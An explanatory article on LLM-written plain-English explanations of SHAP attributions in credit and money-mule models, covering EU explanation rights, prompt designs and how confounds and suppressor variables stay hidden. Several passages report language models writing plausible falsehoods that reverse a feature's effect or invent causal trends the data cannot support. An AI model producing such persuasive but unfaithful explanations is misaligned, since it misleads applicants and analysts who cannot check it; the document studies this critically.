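# Plain-English explanations of AI predictions for lay users, and the data faults they can hide

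## Predictions, attributions and plain-English explanations

A plain-English explanation of an AI prediction is a short text that tells someone without technical training why a computer model made a particular prediction about one person. Lending is the usual example. A model estimates how likely an applicant is to default, and the lender turns the applicant down and sends a letter listing what counted against them. An explanation tool is software that calculates how much each fact about the applicant moved the prediction. More and more of these tools then pass the numbers to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which writes the explanation. The text can be fluent and describe the model correctly even when the model has learned a fault in its training records.

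### From loan records to a refusal

A predictive model of this kind learns from past cases, such as the 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany in the German Credit data set. Each row of that data set is one applicant. The columns that describe the applicant, such as the length of the loan, the balance of their current account and their credit history, are the features. Another column holds the label, the outcome the model has to predict, which in this data set is whether the person was a good or a bad credit risk. Rows with both features and labels make up the training data. Training is an automatic search for rules that predict the labels from the features with few mistakes. A model whose answers are categories, such as good risk and bad risk, is called a classifier.

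Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, trained a classifier on 800 of the German applicants and tested it on the other 200, where it got 76% right. They used a random forest, a common choice for data in tables. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) also used one, to study how people without technical training read explanations of loan predictions. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the features. Each tree learns from a random selection of features, and the majority vote of the trees determines the prediction. Anyone can follow one tree, but nobody can follow all hundred trees in Chromik and colleagues' forest at once, even though it used only seven features.

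A forest can also give a probability, and the lender then has to choose a threshold above which it refuses applicants. Van den Bulck and colleagues set theirs at a predicted risk of 25% and refused 134 of the 200 test applicants. They wanted enough refusals for their statistics; a real lender would presumably set the threshold higher. Wherever it is set, the threshold is part of the reason for any refusal, and an analysis of the applicant's features won't account for it.

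The 76% should also be treated with caution, because the test applicants came from the same files as the training applicants. If a bank keeps its files badly, the fault appears in both sets, and a model that learns the fault scores better on the test.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

The two broad ways to make a model's predictions intelligible are to use a model simple enough to read and to add a post-hoc explanation, which a tool calculates after training, from outside the model's decision procedure. As Chromik and colleagues describe it, a post-hoc tool searches the model's inputs and outputs for regularities. This doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, but the explanation may be too simple. The explanations that applicants receive are also local, meaning that each one covers a single prediction and leaves the reader to guess how the model behaves in general.

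Such a tool usually produces an attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each feature raised or lowered one prediction. The most used method for tabular data is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It uses an idea from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953, a way to share a team's winnings among players who earned them jointly. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for this applicant.

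Suppose a model has two features: A, the length of the loan, and B, the balance of the current account. One applicant wants a long loan and has a low balance. The tool needs four figures:

- With neither feature known, it can only use the model's average prediction over all applicants, say 15%.
- If it fixes A at this applicant's value and lets B vary as it does among other applicants, the average comes to 20%.
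- If it fixes B and lets A vary, the average is 19%.
- With both fixed it has the actual prediction, 30%.

How much A contributed depends on whether it comes in before B or after, so SHAP takes both orders and averages them.

| Order | A (loan length) adds | B (account balance) adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 20 − 15 = 5 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| B first, then A | 30 − 19 = 11 | 19 − 15 = 4 |
| Average | 8 | 7 |

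SHAP attributes 8 percentage points to the loan length and 7 to the balance. These add up to 15, the difference between the average of 15% and this applicant's 30%. SHAP values always add up this way, which is much of their appeal.

For a model with any number of features *n*, the SHAP value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

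Here *N* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the average prediction when the tool fixes the features in *S* and lets the rest vary. The term in square brackets is what feature *i* adds to that average when it joins *S*. The fraction weights this term by the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two features, both weights are one half, as in the table.

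Each added feature doubles the number of groups. Van den Bulck and colleagues removed sex, age and foreign-worker status from the German data, which left 17 features and therefore 131,072 groups. Practical tools need shortcuts, and they used TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of decision trees.

The SHAP values don't show how much of the risk comes from the two features in combination. Loan length alone adds 5 points and the balance alone adds 4, but together they add 15. SHAP splits the remaining 6 points evenly, 3 to each. With the balance fixed and the loan length left open, the model's average prediction is 19%, not the 22% that an applicant might reasonably infer from seeing "+8" beside the loan length. The prediction for a particular shorter loan may differ again, and the only way to get it is to run the model on that loan.

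### Why the numbers became paragraphs

Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that loan applicants, job applicants and students have no way to interpret a SHAP value of +0.135. On a probability scale, it means that a feature accounts for 13.5 percentage points of the difference between an applicant's prediction and the average prediction. A person can't tell from the number alone which scale it uses or that it is measured relative to an average.

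People can also feel that they understand an explanation when they don't. Chromik and colleagues asked 40 participants in moderated sessions, and then 107 crowd workers online, to act as private lenders on a fictional lending platform. The participants saw 16 loan requests with predicted default risks, in a spreadsheet-like table whose cells were shaded by Shapley value. They felt they understood the model less after the researchers tested them on it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overrate their grasp of how a thing works until they have to explain it. The result applies only by analogy to refused applicants reading prose, because these participants were playing lenders and looking at shaded cells. Training may not be much protection. Chromik and colleagues cite earlier work by Kaur and colleagues, in which data scientists and machine-learning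 engineers took the charts from explanation tools at face value and failed to use them to find problems in the data or the model.

Charts also have a practical drawback: tools often draw SHAP values as a bar chart, which becomes unmanageable with more than 100 features. Kalyan Veeramachaneni, whose group at MIT built an early system for turning SHAP values into text, explained in MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language* that if researchers show only the top ten features, people may wonder about one that is missing. He thinks prose spares researchers that choice, which seems optimistic. In the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, someone had still chosen which features to include, because the language models received SHAP values for only the top three. Readers also have less reason to ask about the other fourteen when they see a smooth paragraph than when they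 see a truncated chart.

Researchers call an explanation a narrative when it links the features to the decision as causes and effects. Earlier systems mostly restated the scores as sentences. One narrative that Van den Bulck and colleagues generated for a German applicant begins with the refusal and a 70% likelihood of credit risk. It then names the 48-month repayment period as the most influential factor, "dramatically longer than the average of around 18 months" among approved applicants. It goes on to discuss the account balance and then, "on a more positive note", the applicant's credit history. A lay user, meaning a reader without training in statistics or machine learning, can follow this more easily than numerical scores. It is also more persuasive. The language model added the word "dramatically" and the suggestion that a comparison with approved applicants drove the result.

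### The legal right to an explanation

In Europe, lenders also have a legal reason to produce such texts. The leading case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was in fact good, according to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, grants to people subject to automated decisions.

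The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how (press release *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the company claims trade secrets, it must show the material to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the interests. The judges also suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. This is sensible, but a SHAP list does not provide that information, so the applicant cannot work out the new result by subtracting 8 from 30.

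Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must provide them. The European Commission's *Article 86* page lists the conditions: the system must be one that the Act classes as high-risk in its Annex III, which includes credit scoring of individuals; the decision must have legal or similarly serious effects; and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. In its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer federation BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR explanation does.

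It is not clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed much of the Act but kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its wording it already applies. But the rules that make a system "high-risk" are in the postponed part. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the Annex III rules under December 2027 and gives no separate date for Article 86. A lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, so the right cannot yet be used. The amended Act also covers high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards,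 with a separate 2030 deadline for systems that public authorities use. For now, someone denied credit because of an automated score has a stronger case under the GDPR.

The postponed provisions include Article 10, which requires developers of high-risk systems to train them on data that meet set quality criteria. The duty to explain a decision may therefore take effect more than a year before the duty to train the system on such data.

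### Three gaps between the text and the world

The applicant's actual circumstances go through several translations before they become the paragraph in the letter, and each translation can go wrong separately. The faults occur in three gaps.

- Text against attribution: the narrative tells the applicant that the low account balance helped the application, when SHAP had it raising the risk by 7 points.
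- Attribution against model: SHAP lists 8 points and 7 points as if the two features worked separately, when 6 of those points arise only from the combination.
- Model against world: the model treats long loans as a danger sign because the bank happened to sell most of them just before a recession, and it was the recession that ruined the borrowers.

Each gap needs its own check. To check the text's faithfulness to the attribution, a person or a program can compare the two and see whether the narrative gets the features, signs, order and values right. Van den Bulck and colleagues treat the attribution as the ground truth for that comparison, which is reasonable for their purpose but leaves the attribution itself untested. Researchers call the match between attribution and model fidelity, and they can test it by running the model on altered inputs. Checking the model against the world takes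 someone who knows how the records came about, because running the model again on the same records will not help.

Plausibility, a separate property, is how convincing an explanation is to its reader, whether or not it is correct. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that language models wrote plausible falsehoods, which sound reasonable but contradict the attribution. An applicant who sees only the letter cannot catch them, because a lay reader can judge only an explanation's plausibility.

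The recession case is worse because the explanation contains no such falsehood to catch. The model does rely on loan length, as the SHAP values show, and the narrative gives the correct sign and rank. The applicant reads that a long repayment period counted against them and readily believes it, since long loans sound risky. But the model has learned a data artefact, a pattern that comes from how the data were collected or labelled and not from the thing the model is meant to predict. If the model had relied on the day of the week, the applicant would probably have complained. Because this artefact looks like common sense, they see no reason to, and they may ask for a shorter loan that does nothing to make them a safer borrower.

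A better language model would not fix this, since it would only pass the artefact on more exactly. The Court's standard does not obviously cover the problem either, because the lender can truthfully describe which data it used and how. BEUC hopes that an explanation could reveal that a system "used biased data or was not properly validated", and gives this as a reason for having the right. In the recession case, revealing this would require the dates on which the bank sold its long loans and some account of what happened to the economy afterwards. The attribution that the language model works from contains neither.

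## How a tool turns a prediction into a paragraph

In the recession example, the dates on which the bank sold its loans had disappeared well before a language model wrote anything. An explanation tool works in steps. SHAP or a similar method first produces an attribution, then a program picks out the largest contributions and puts them into a prompt, the instructions and data that it sends to the language model. Some tools also grade the finished text automatically. Each step works only from the previous step's output, so it cannot recover what an earlier step left out, though a language model can easily write something plausible in its place.

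### From the training data to a short list

A training table contains only what someone chose to record about each applicant. It usually omits which branch sold the loan and why a clerk called a borrower a bad risk. Training loses more information, because the finished model contains rules but not the applications they came from. A predicted risk of 30% looks the same whether the training data included 500 similar applicants or five.

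SHAP divides up the 30% without adding any of this back. Its values also don't show whether the prediction was right. The attribution for a mistaken refusal looks as orderly as the attribution for a correct one.

A program then shortens the list. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singapore bank OCBC that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The detection model uses 280 features, but the language model receives only the ten with the largest SHAP values, positive or negative. Across 400 customers in the bank's tests, the 15 features that mattered most overall accounted for about 46% of the total importance. Ten features chosen separately for each customer may well cover more, but much of a typical score probably still comes from features the text doesn't mention.

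Many of the 280 inputs also overlap. For instance, the ratio of money coming in to money going out appears for periods of 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. If the bank had recorded incoming payments wrongly, SHAP could spread the effect over all four ratios, and each share might be too small to reach the top ten.

### Inside one prompt

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, publish the structure of their prompt with an example from football. Their model uses a team's match statistics from the 2018 World Cup to predict whether one of its players will be Man of the Match. The prompt begins with the purpose of the explanation, a short account of SHAP and a description of the data set and the task. Then comes a table:

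| Feature | SHAP value | Feature value | Average | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 0.134 | 2 | 1.3 | |
| Attempts | −0.051 | 8 | 12.3 | |

The two goals raised the predicted probability by 13.4 percentage points. The eight attempts on goal, fewer than the average of 12.3, lowered it by 5.1 points. The last column is for a short description of each feature and is blank in the example. In actual use, the table has four rows, for the four features with the largest SHAP values.

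The prediction, here a 55% probability, and a set of rules follow the table. The rules require the language model to write a coherent story of about ten sentences, without tables or lists. The story must make clear how important each feature was and whether it raised or lowered the probability, and briefly suggest why the feature could have had that effect.

The resulting narrative opens with the 55%. It then says the two goals "significantly boosted their chances of winning the award". It describes this effect as logical because goals are key to a team's performance and to a player's chance of standing out. Next, it describes the eight attempts as a low number that counted against the team.

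Most of this narrative comes from the table. The table lists the number of goals, "significantly" replaces 0.134, and the judgement that eight attempts is low is based on the average. The language model added the remark about standing out. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such a remark an assumption, and nobody can check it against the SHAP values, because they contain no reasons. The narrative also describes the team's real chances of the award, whereas SHAP measured a change in the model's estimate.

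The reader learns nothing about the data behind the estimate. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) reports that the football data set has only 128 rows, but the prompt's structure does not require that number. It also does not require a note on who chose the Man of the Match, which affects what the label measures. The averages come from the whole training set and hide any small groups in it. For example, teams that went to extra time had more minutes in which to shoot, but the average of 12.3 includes them with the rest. A developer could add such warnings to the description of the data set, but that description usually covers only the features and the task, and the developer may not know of the problem.

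### Asking the language model for reasons

The instruction to suggest reasons is the riskiest line in the prompt. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues imagine a SHAP table in which exercise misleadingly appears to be bad for health. A language model that has to explain this will try to produce an interpretation.

XAIstories, an earlier tool, has similar rules. In the version that Cedro and Martens print, the language model must interpret the direction of each feature's effect, with the advice "Try to introduce external knowledge that you might have." If an effect has no simple explanation, the language model should consider the other features when interpreting it. This rule seems bad for catching data faults, because an effect that makes no sense is one of the few signs of a fault that can reach the SHAP table, and the language model is instructed to make sense of it.

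Some developers ask the language model only to put the attribution scores into words. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for explaining models that classify text, takes this approach. It doesn't ask the language model for its own explanation of the decision, which might not match what the classifier did. In the paper's example, the classifier got the film review "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie" wrong. A plain account of the scores gives the reader some chance of working out which words misled the classifier. But this approach only removes invented reasons, and it doesn't reveal a fault in how someone labelled the reviews either.

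### Templates, narrators and conversations

The simplest method is to use a template, a fixed sentence with gaps for the features and their effects. A template cannot invent a reason, but the result reads like a form. Researchers have also fine-tuned smaller language models such as T5 and BART, training them further on examples of the text they should produce. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues note that the goal at that stage was strictly to summarise the numbers.

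XAIstories, presented in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023), uses GPT-4 without any sample narratives, an approach known as zero-shot prompting. The prompt describes the data and SHAP, then asks for a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made its prediction. The story must focus on the features with the largest SHAP values, end with a summary and stay within eight sentences. Martens and colleagues chose the length limit and the summary partly because research on science communication suggests that these make a narrative more persuasive. The tool is therefore designed to produce plausible stories, and five of the data scientists they surveyed objected that the stories made assumptions that might not be correct.

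The prompt also includes whether the prediction turned out to be right. That is easy to supply in a test on old data, but a lender writing a refusal letter cannot know whether the applicant would have repaid. Martens and colleagues also define a version called LLMstories, in which the language model produces a story without any attribution, using only the case, the prediction and a description of the features.

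In *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024), the user writes three to five short narratives, and a language model called the narrator imitates their style. The basic prompt contains much less than the football one. For a house-price model, it has a one-line context and entries such as a second floor of 983 square feet with a SHAP value of about 16,217. The narrator turns that entry into a sentence saying that the second floor adds about $16,200 to the price. The prompt does not ask for reasons, but the narrator may copy faults from its examples. One sample narrative about a pupil includes the claim "we have seen that male students tend to be more likely to fail", which a SHAP value for one pupil cannot support.

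A second language model, the grader, checks each narrative's accuracy and completeness against the attribution and compares its style with the user's examples. A formula scores conciseness by word count. If the total score is too low, the tool can show the reader a chart instead. Writing and grading a narrative cost less than half a US cent, so a lender could afford to do it for every letter.

However, the grader has no access to the data. Zytek and colleagues suspect that this is why it gave one set of narratives about PDF files zero for accuracy. The narratives contained phrases like "the larger file size", and the grader had no data on the usual size. The grader also marks conciseness, and adding a sentence to warn that the data include few similar cases can only lower that mark.

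*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) builds the same kind of checking into the writing. Several agents, which are language models with separate roles, write a narrative, compare it with the SHAP table and revise it over several rounds. He and Martens assume that the table is faithful to the model, so more rounds can make the narrative match the table more closely but don't check it against anything else.

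*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents a dialogue system that lets users ask for some of the missing information. The user types a question, and a language model translates it into a command. TalkToModel runs the command on the prediction model and the data, then puts the result into a template. It also tries several attribution methods and picks the one that best matches the prediction model, a check that the other tools leave out.

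The available commands include counts, summary statistics and a search for patterns in the model's mistakes. In a sample conversation about diabetes predictions, the user asks which patients over 30 the model tends to get wrong. The reply lists groups of patients with their sizes. The model was wrong about 62.3% of the 53 patients in one group and about both patients in another. The size of the second group would warn a careful reader that its error rate is based on too little data.

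Readers have to think of the question, though, and an applicant holding a letter has nobody to ask. The translation was also unreliable, as even the best version produced exactly the right command for only 63.5% of test questions about the German Credit data and 76.8% of those about diabetes. Current language models would presumably do much better, but they would still search the same table. If the wrong diagnoses are in the label column, TalkToModel counts them as correct.

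### Descriptions and narratives

A description, unlike a narrative, only lists the features and their effects on the prediction. Cedro and Martens argue that most tools produce descriptions and that people understand narratives better. They compared several tools by giving each the same SHAP values for a 22-year-old woman in the German Credit data. She rented her home and wanted to borrow 3,632, and the model predicted that she was a good credit risk. The largest SHAP values were +0.13 for the loan amount and −0.12 for her age. The table summarises each tool's explanation of these values. Two of the explanations come from variants of Explingo that Cedro and Martens added, one without sample narratives and one with rules for writing a narrative.

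| Tool | Effect of the loan amount | Effect of her age |
|---|---|---|
| TalkToModel | Positive influence on the prediction | Negative influence on the prediction |
| Explingo without samples | Made a "bad" rating more likely | Also raised the risk |
| Explingo with narrative rules | Made a "bad" rating more likely | Slightly reduced the risk |
| XAIstories | May signal confidence in repayment | Might raise concerns, but other factors outweighed it |

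The texts differ on what a plus sign means. In their own worked example, which appears to use the same applicant, Cedro and Martens take it to mean a push towards *bad* risk, so her youth helped her. The arithmetic is consistent with this, since the five largest values add up to −0.09 and the prediction was good. If they are right, XAIstories came up with a reason why the loan amount helped her when it had counted against her. Both Explingo variants have the loan amount's effect backwards if a plus sign means a push towards *good* risk instead. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by supplying SHAP values for only one outcome and telling the language model to describe every effect relative to that outcome.

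A reader puzzled by TalkToModel's description could at least ask what "negative influence" means. The XAIstories text is less likely to puzzle a reader. If a 22-year-old's age really did count in her favour, that is odd enough to make someone check the data, but the story instead gives the familiar explanation that young borrowers are a worry.

Cedro and Martens propose seven measures of how far a text has the form of a narrative. Most of them use perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, with lower values for more predictable text. One measure shuffles the sentences and calculates how much the perplexity rises:

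$$\text{Continuous Structure Rate}=\frac{PPL_{\text{shuffled}}-PPL_{\text{ordered}}}{PPL_{\text{ordered}}}$$

Their sample narrative rises 52%, from 15.10 to 22.89, and their sample description rises 40%, from 4.65 to 6.49. Sentence order matters more in the narrative, as one would expect of a story.

Another measure looks for causes. It uses a list of 19 words and phrases such as "because" and "as a result", and calculates

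$$\frac{r}{\text{CER}^2}$$

where CER is the share of the text that these markers make up, and *r* is smaller the faster the text becomes predictable as sentences accumulate. Lower scores indicate a stronger narrative. The sample description contains no such markers, so it has no score at all.

Cedro and Martens wrote a passage of nonsense to show how easily bad text can score well on older measures of text quality. It includes the line "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction", and it did about as well as the real narrative on several of those measures. But the nonsense uses seven of the 19 markers in six sentences, a higher density than in the real narrative, so it would probably score well on the new cause-and-effect measure too. In tests on six data sets, with no human readers, the seven measures together ranked XAIstories above the templates. No two tools differed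 significantly on the cause-and-effect measure alone, although the test was strict with only six data sets.

None of the seven measures can show whether a stated cause is true. A narrative that calls renting a cause could mean that renting moved the model's score or that renting makes people less likely to repay. SHAP is evidence only for the first meaning, but the second makes a story flow better. When Cedro and Martens added their narrative rules to the XAIstories prompt, the text about the 22-year-old ended by suggesting that the prediction might reflect "broader trends where responsible young renters can still be reliable borrowers", although the language model had received no information about trends. A more narrative text is therefore likely to contain more claims about the world that its data cannot support.

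### The money-mule alerts at OCBC

Most studies of these tools use public data sets, so OCBC's live system is a useful exception. Its users are financial-crime analysts, who have more expertise than a refused applicant. The bank previously relied on fixed rules, such as flagging customers who made too many transactions. Early versions of the new system showed a probability and a chart of SHAP values, which analysts found slow to interpret. The bank then added a language model that lists red flags in plain English, with a reason and the supporting features for each.

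The share of alerts that analysts confirmed as money mules rose from 61% under the old rules to 89% with the new system, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. Confirmed mules therefore rose from roughly 129 to 269 a month, with fewer false alarms. These figures compare the whole new system with the old rules, and most of the gain presumably comes from the better model. Zhang and colleagues did not compare analysts who had the text with analysts who had only the chart. The evidence for the text itself is feedback from three analysts, who said that it took less mental effort and helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible. The bank reports no figures for time saved or mistakes avoided.

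The bank had independent evaluators rate texts from three language models without knowing which model had written each one. All 20 alerts in this test were confirmed mules, so it can't show what the language model writes about an innocent customer or how convincing that text would be. The text can also affect the 89% success rate, because analysts see it when they review an alert and their verdicts determine the rate. Those verdicts are also used for retraining. If a persuasive text led an analyst to confirm a false alarm, the bank would count it as a success and train the next model on it.

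Under the prompt, the language model must not speculate beyond the data, but it must also give red flags that explain the customer's current score, which presupposes that the score makes sense. In one published narrative, the language model wrote that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)", and that this could point to the criminal use of established accounts. The scoring model's most influential feature overall is the number of days since the customer's birth, so quite possibly the customer was 32 years old. The analyst confirmed the alert as a mule case, which may well have been correct for other reasons.

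The prompt contains nothing about where the labels came from. The bank counted customers as mules if the police had ordered the seizure of their funds or its own investigators had confirmed the case. This gave 1,680 mules and 496 customers whom investigators had cleared. To get closer to the real population, the bank added unlabelled customers as non-mules until there were five non-mules for every mule. On those figures, nobody had reached a verdict on more than nine in ten of the "non-mules".

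This matters for age, the most influential feature. Older customers get higher scores, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may be more vulnerable to recruitment by criminals. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if the customers the bank added to its training data were younger, on average, than those the police and investigators had looked into. The bank could check by comparing the ages of the two groups. An analyst who reads only that a customer's age raised the score has no reason to ask for this comparison.

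## Confounds, hidden groups and suppressor variables

SHAP can accurately describe a model that has learned a misleading pattern from its training records, as may have happened with age at OCBC. An invented example with round numbers shows how such a pattern gets from the records into a letter.

### Two branches and a paper form

A bank has two branches with 1,000 past loans each. At branch A, 5% of borrowers defaulted and 10% had applied on paper. At branch B, 25% defaulted and 90% had applied on paper. Within each branch, paper and online applicants defaulted at the same rate.

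| | Paper applicants | Of whom defaulted | Online applicants | Of whom defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch A | 100 | 5 | 900 | 45 |
| Branch B | 900 | 225 | 100 | 25 |
| Both | 1,000 | 230 (23%) | 1,000 | 70 (7%) |

With the branches combined, 23% of paper applicants defaulted, compared with 7% of online applicants. This is because most paper applications came from the branch with most of the defaults, not because the form affects anyone's ability to repay. Statisticians call the branch a confound, an unrecorded or ignored cause that makes a feature and the outcome vary together.

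Suppose the bank's training table has a column for the form but none for the branch. A model's best predictions are then 23% for paper applicants and 7% for online ones. The average is 15%, and because the form is the only feature, SHAP assigns the whole difference of +8 points to paper. This explanation is faithful to the model. A language model told to suggest reasons might then write that paper applicants tend to be less organised with their finances, which most readers would find believable.

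Testing the model on other loans from the same branches wouldn't reveal the fault, because about 23% of the paper applicants in the test would default, as predicted. The errors fall on two groups that the table doesn't show separately. The 100 paper applicants at branch A get a predicted risk of 23% when their real risk is 5%, and the 100 online applicants at branch B get 7% when theirs is 25%. With a threshold of 20%, the bank refuses the first group and lends to the second. An applicant who reapplies online because of the letter lowers their predicted risk to 7% without becoming more likely to repay. If branch B switches to online forms, the model will predict 7% for all its borrowers.

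### What changes when the bank records the branch

If the table also has a column for the branch, an ideal model ignores the form and predicts 5% at A and 25% at B. For a paper applicant at B, SHAP then has 10 points to divide between the form and the branch. How it divides them depends on a detail that a letter is unlikely to mention. SHAP fixes some features and lets the rest vary, and there are two ways of letting them vary:

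$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* with subscript *S* is this applicant's values for the fixed features, and the barred *S* marks all the other features. Interventional SHAP, on the left, breaks the correlation between features by fixing the form as "paper" and drawing the branch from all 2,000 applicants, half of whom are at B. Conditional SHAP, on the right, keeps the correlation by drawing the branch only from paper applicants, 90% of whom are at B.

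| What the tool fixes | Interventional average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 15% |
| Paper form | 15% | 23% |
| Branch B | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 25% | 25% |

In the interventional version, the form adds nothing in either order, so paper gets 0 and the branch gets +10. In the conditional version, paper adds 8 points if it comes before the branch and 0 if it comes after, so it gets an average of +4 and the branch gets +6. The conditional result is odder for a paper applicant at branch A, whose predicted risk is 5%, because the branch gets −14 but the form still gets +4. This applicant could read that applying on paper counted against them, although the model does not use the form.

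Readers can't tell from the name "SHAP" which version a tool uses. SHAP's inventors proposed conditional averages but approximated them with interventional ones to save computation, according to *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023).

Critics of the conditional version object that it credits features the model never uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed this on health survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit, but conditional SHAP gave it some because it correlates with features the model uses. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) works through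 a two-feature case much like the bank's and concludes that conditional values can mislead, especially when features correlate strongly.

Yet crediting an unused feature can be useful. The bank's original model uses only the form, but suppose the bank kept its branch records in another file. An analyst who adds the branch to a conditional SHAP calculation finds that the model's average prediction at branch B is 21.4%. The form then gets +4.8 points and the branch +3.2, although the model doesn't use the branch. The branch's credit is a clue that the form is standing in for it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects this property with redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, where an innocent-looking feature can stand in for a forbidden one. Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis can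 also find such stand-ins. Both methods work only if someone recorded the branch.

The interventional version has a different weakness. It mixes features freely, so it can run the model on people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and the model's output for them is little better than a guess. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots an example with two correlated features, where the method evaluates the model at some points well outside the training data. For this reason, Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values in risk management, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost every purpose, arguing that conditional ones confuse association with causation.

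For refused loans, Chen and colleagues favour the interventional version, and they tested it on records from the lending site LendingClub. They trained a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features, to predict defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by one version of SHAP or the other, then set up to ten of them, one after another, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. But this result was close to guaranteed. In a model that adds up weighted features, the interventional SHAP value of feature *i* is

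$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

where β is the feature's weight, *x* is the applicant's value and μ is the average value. That is exactly how far the model's total moves when someone sets the feature to its average. The experiment also measured only the model's prediction and not whether anyone became likelier to repay. By the same measure, telling the bank's paper applicants to reapply online would be excellent advice.

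Conditional SHAP did better in their other experiment, which used gene-activity data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A ranking by conditional values found more of the 40, because it spread credit among correlated genes when the model had used only a few of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the right version depends on whether the user wants to know about the model or the data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) recommends interventional values for a court and conditional values for a hospital, though it argues that conditional values are also true to the model. A refusal letter fits neither case neatly, since the law is concerned with how the lender used the applicant's data and the applicant probably wants to know what is wrong with their finances.

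In practice, a model may still use a redundant feature. Suppose the bank's model is a random forest that averages the estimates of its trees, half of which are given only the form and half only the branch. The forest predicts 14% for a paper applicant at branch A, nearly three times the real risk. Interventional SHAP gives paper +4, which is correct this time because the model does use the form. The branch itself doesn't cause default either. If a large factory near branch B had closed, "+10 for your branch" would hide the closure just as the form hid the branch.

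### A feature that only cancels noise

A model can also make good use of a column that has no connection with the outcome at all. Suppose that a lender judges whether applicants' finances are sound from the balance of their current account. The balance depends partly on soundness and partly on how recently the person was paid. Let *z* be +1 for sound finances and −1 for unsound ones, in equal numbers, and let *η* be the payday effect, measured so that its average is 0. The lender records two features:

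$$x_1=z+\eta\quad\text{(balance)}\qquad\qquad x_2=\eta\quad\text{(payday effect)}$$

Payday is unrelated to soundness, so *x*₂ alone predicts no better than chance. The balance alone predicts soundness imperfectly. But *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *z*, so a model that subtracts *x*₂ from *x*₁ is always right. Statisticians call *x*₂ a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the outcome but that a model can use to cancel noise in another feature. Wilming and colleagues use these same equations, without the payday story, to examine a range of explanation methods.

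Take a sound applicant with a balance of 3 and a payday effect of 2. The model's output is 3 − 2 = 1. Its weights are 1 and −1 and both averages are 0, so the SHAP values are

$$\phi_1=1\times(3-0)=+3\qquad\qquad\phi_2=-1\times(2-0)=-2$$

They correctly add up to 1, but a narrative based on them would present the applicant's recent payday as counting against them. Suppose another applicant has equally sound finances but was paid weeks ago, with a payday effect of −2 and therefore a balance of −1. The model's output is again 1, but SHAP gives −1 for the balance and +2 for the payday effect. Two people with the same finances and the same prediction would get opposite explanations. Moving their payday wouldn't help either of them, because their balance would change with it.

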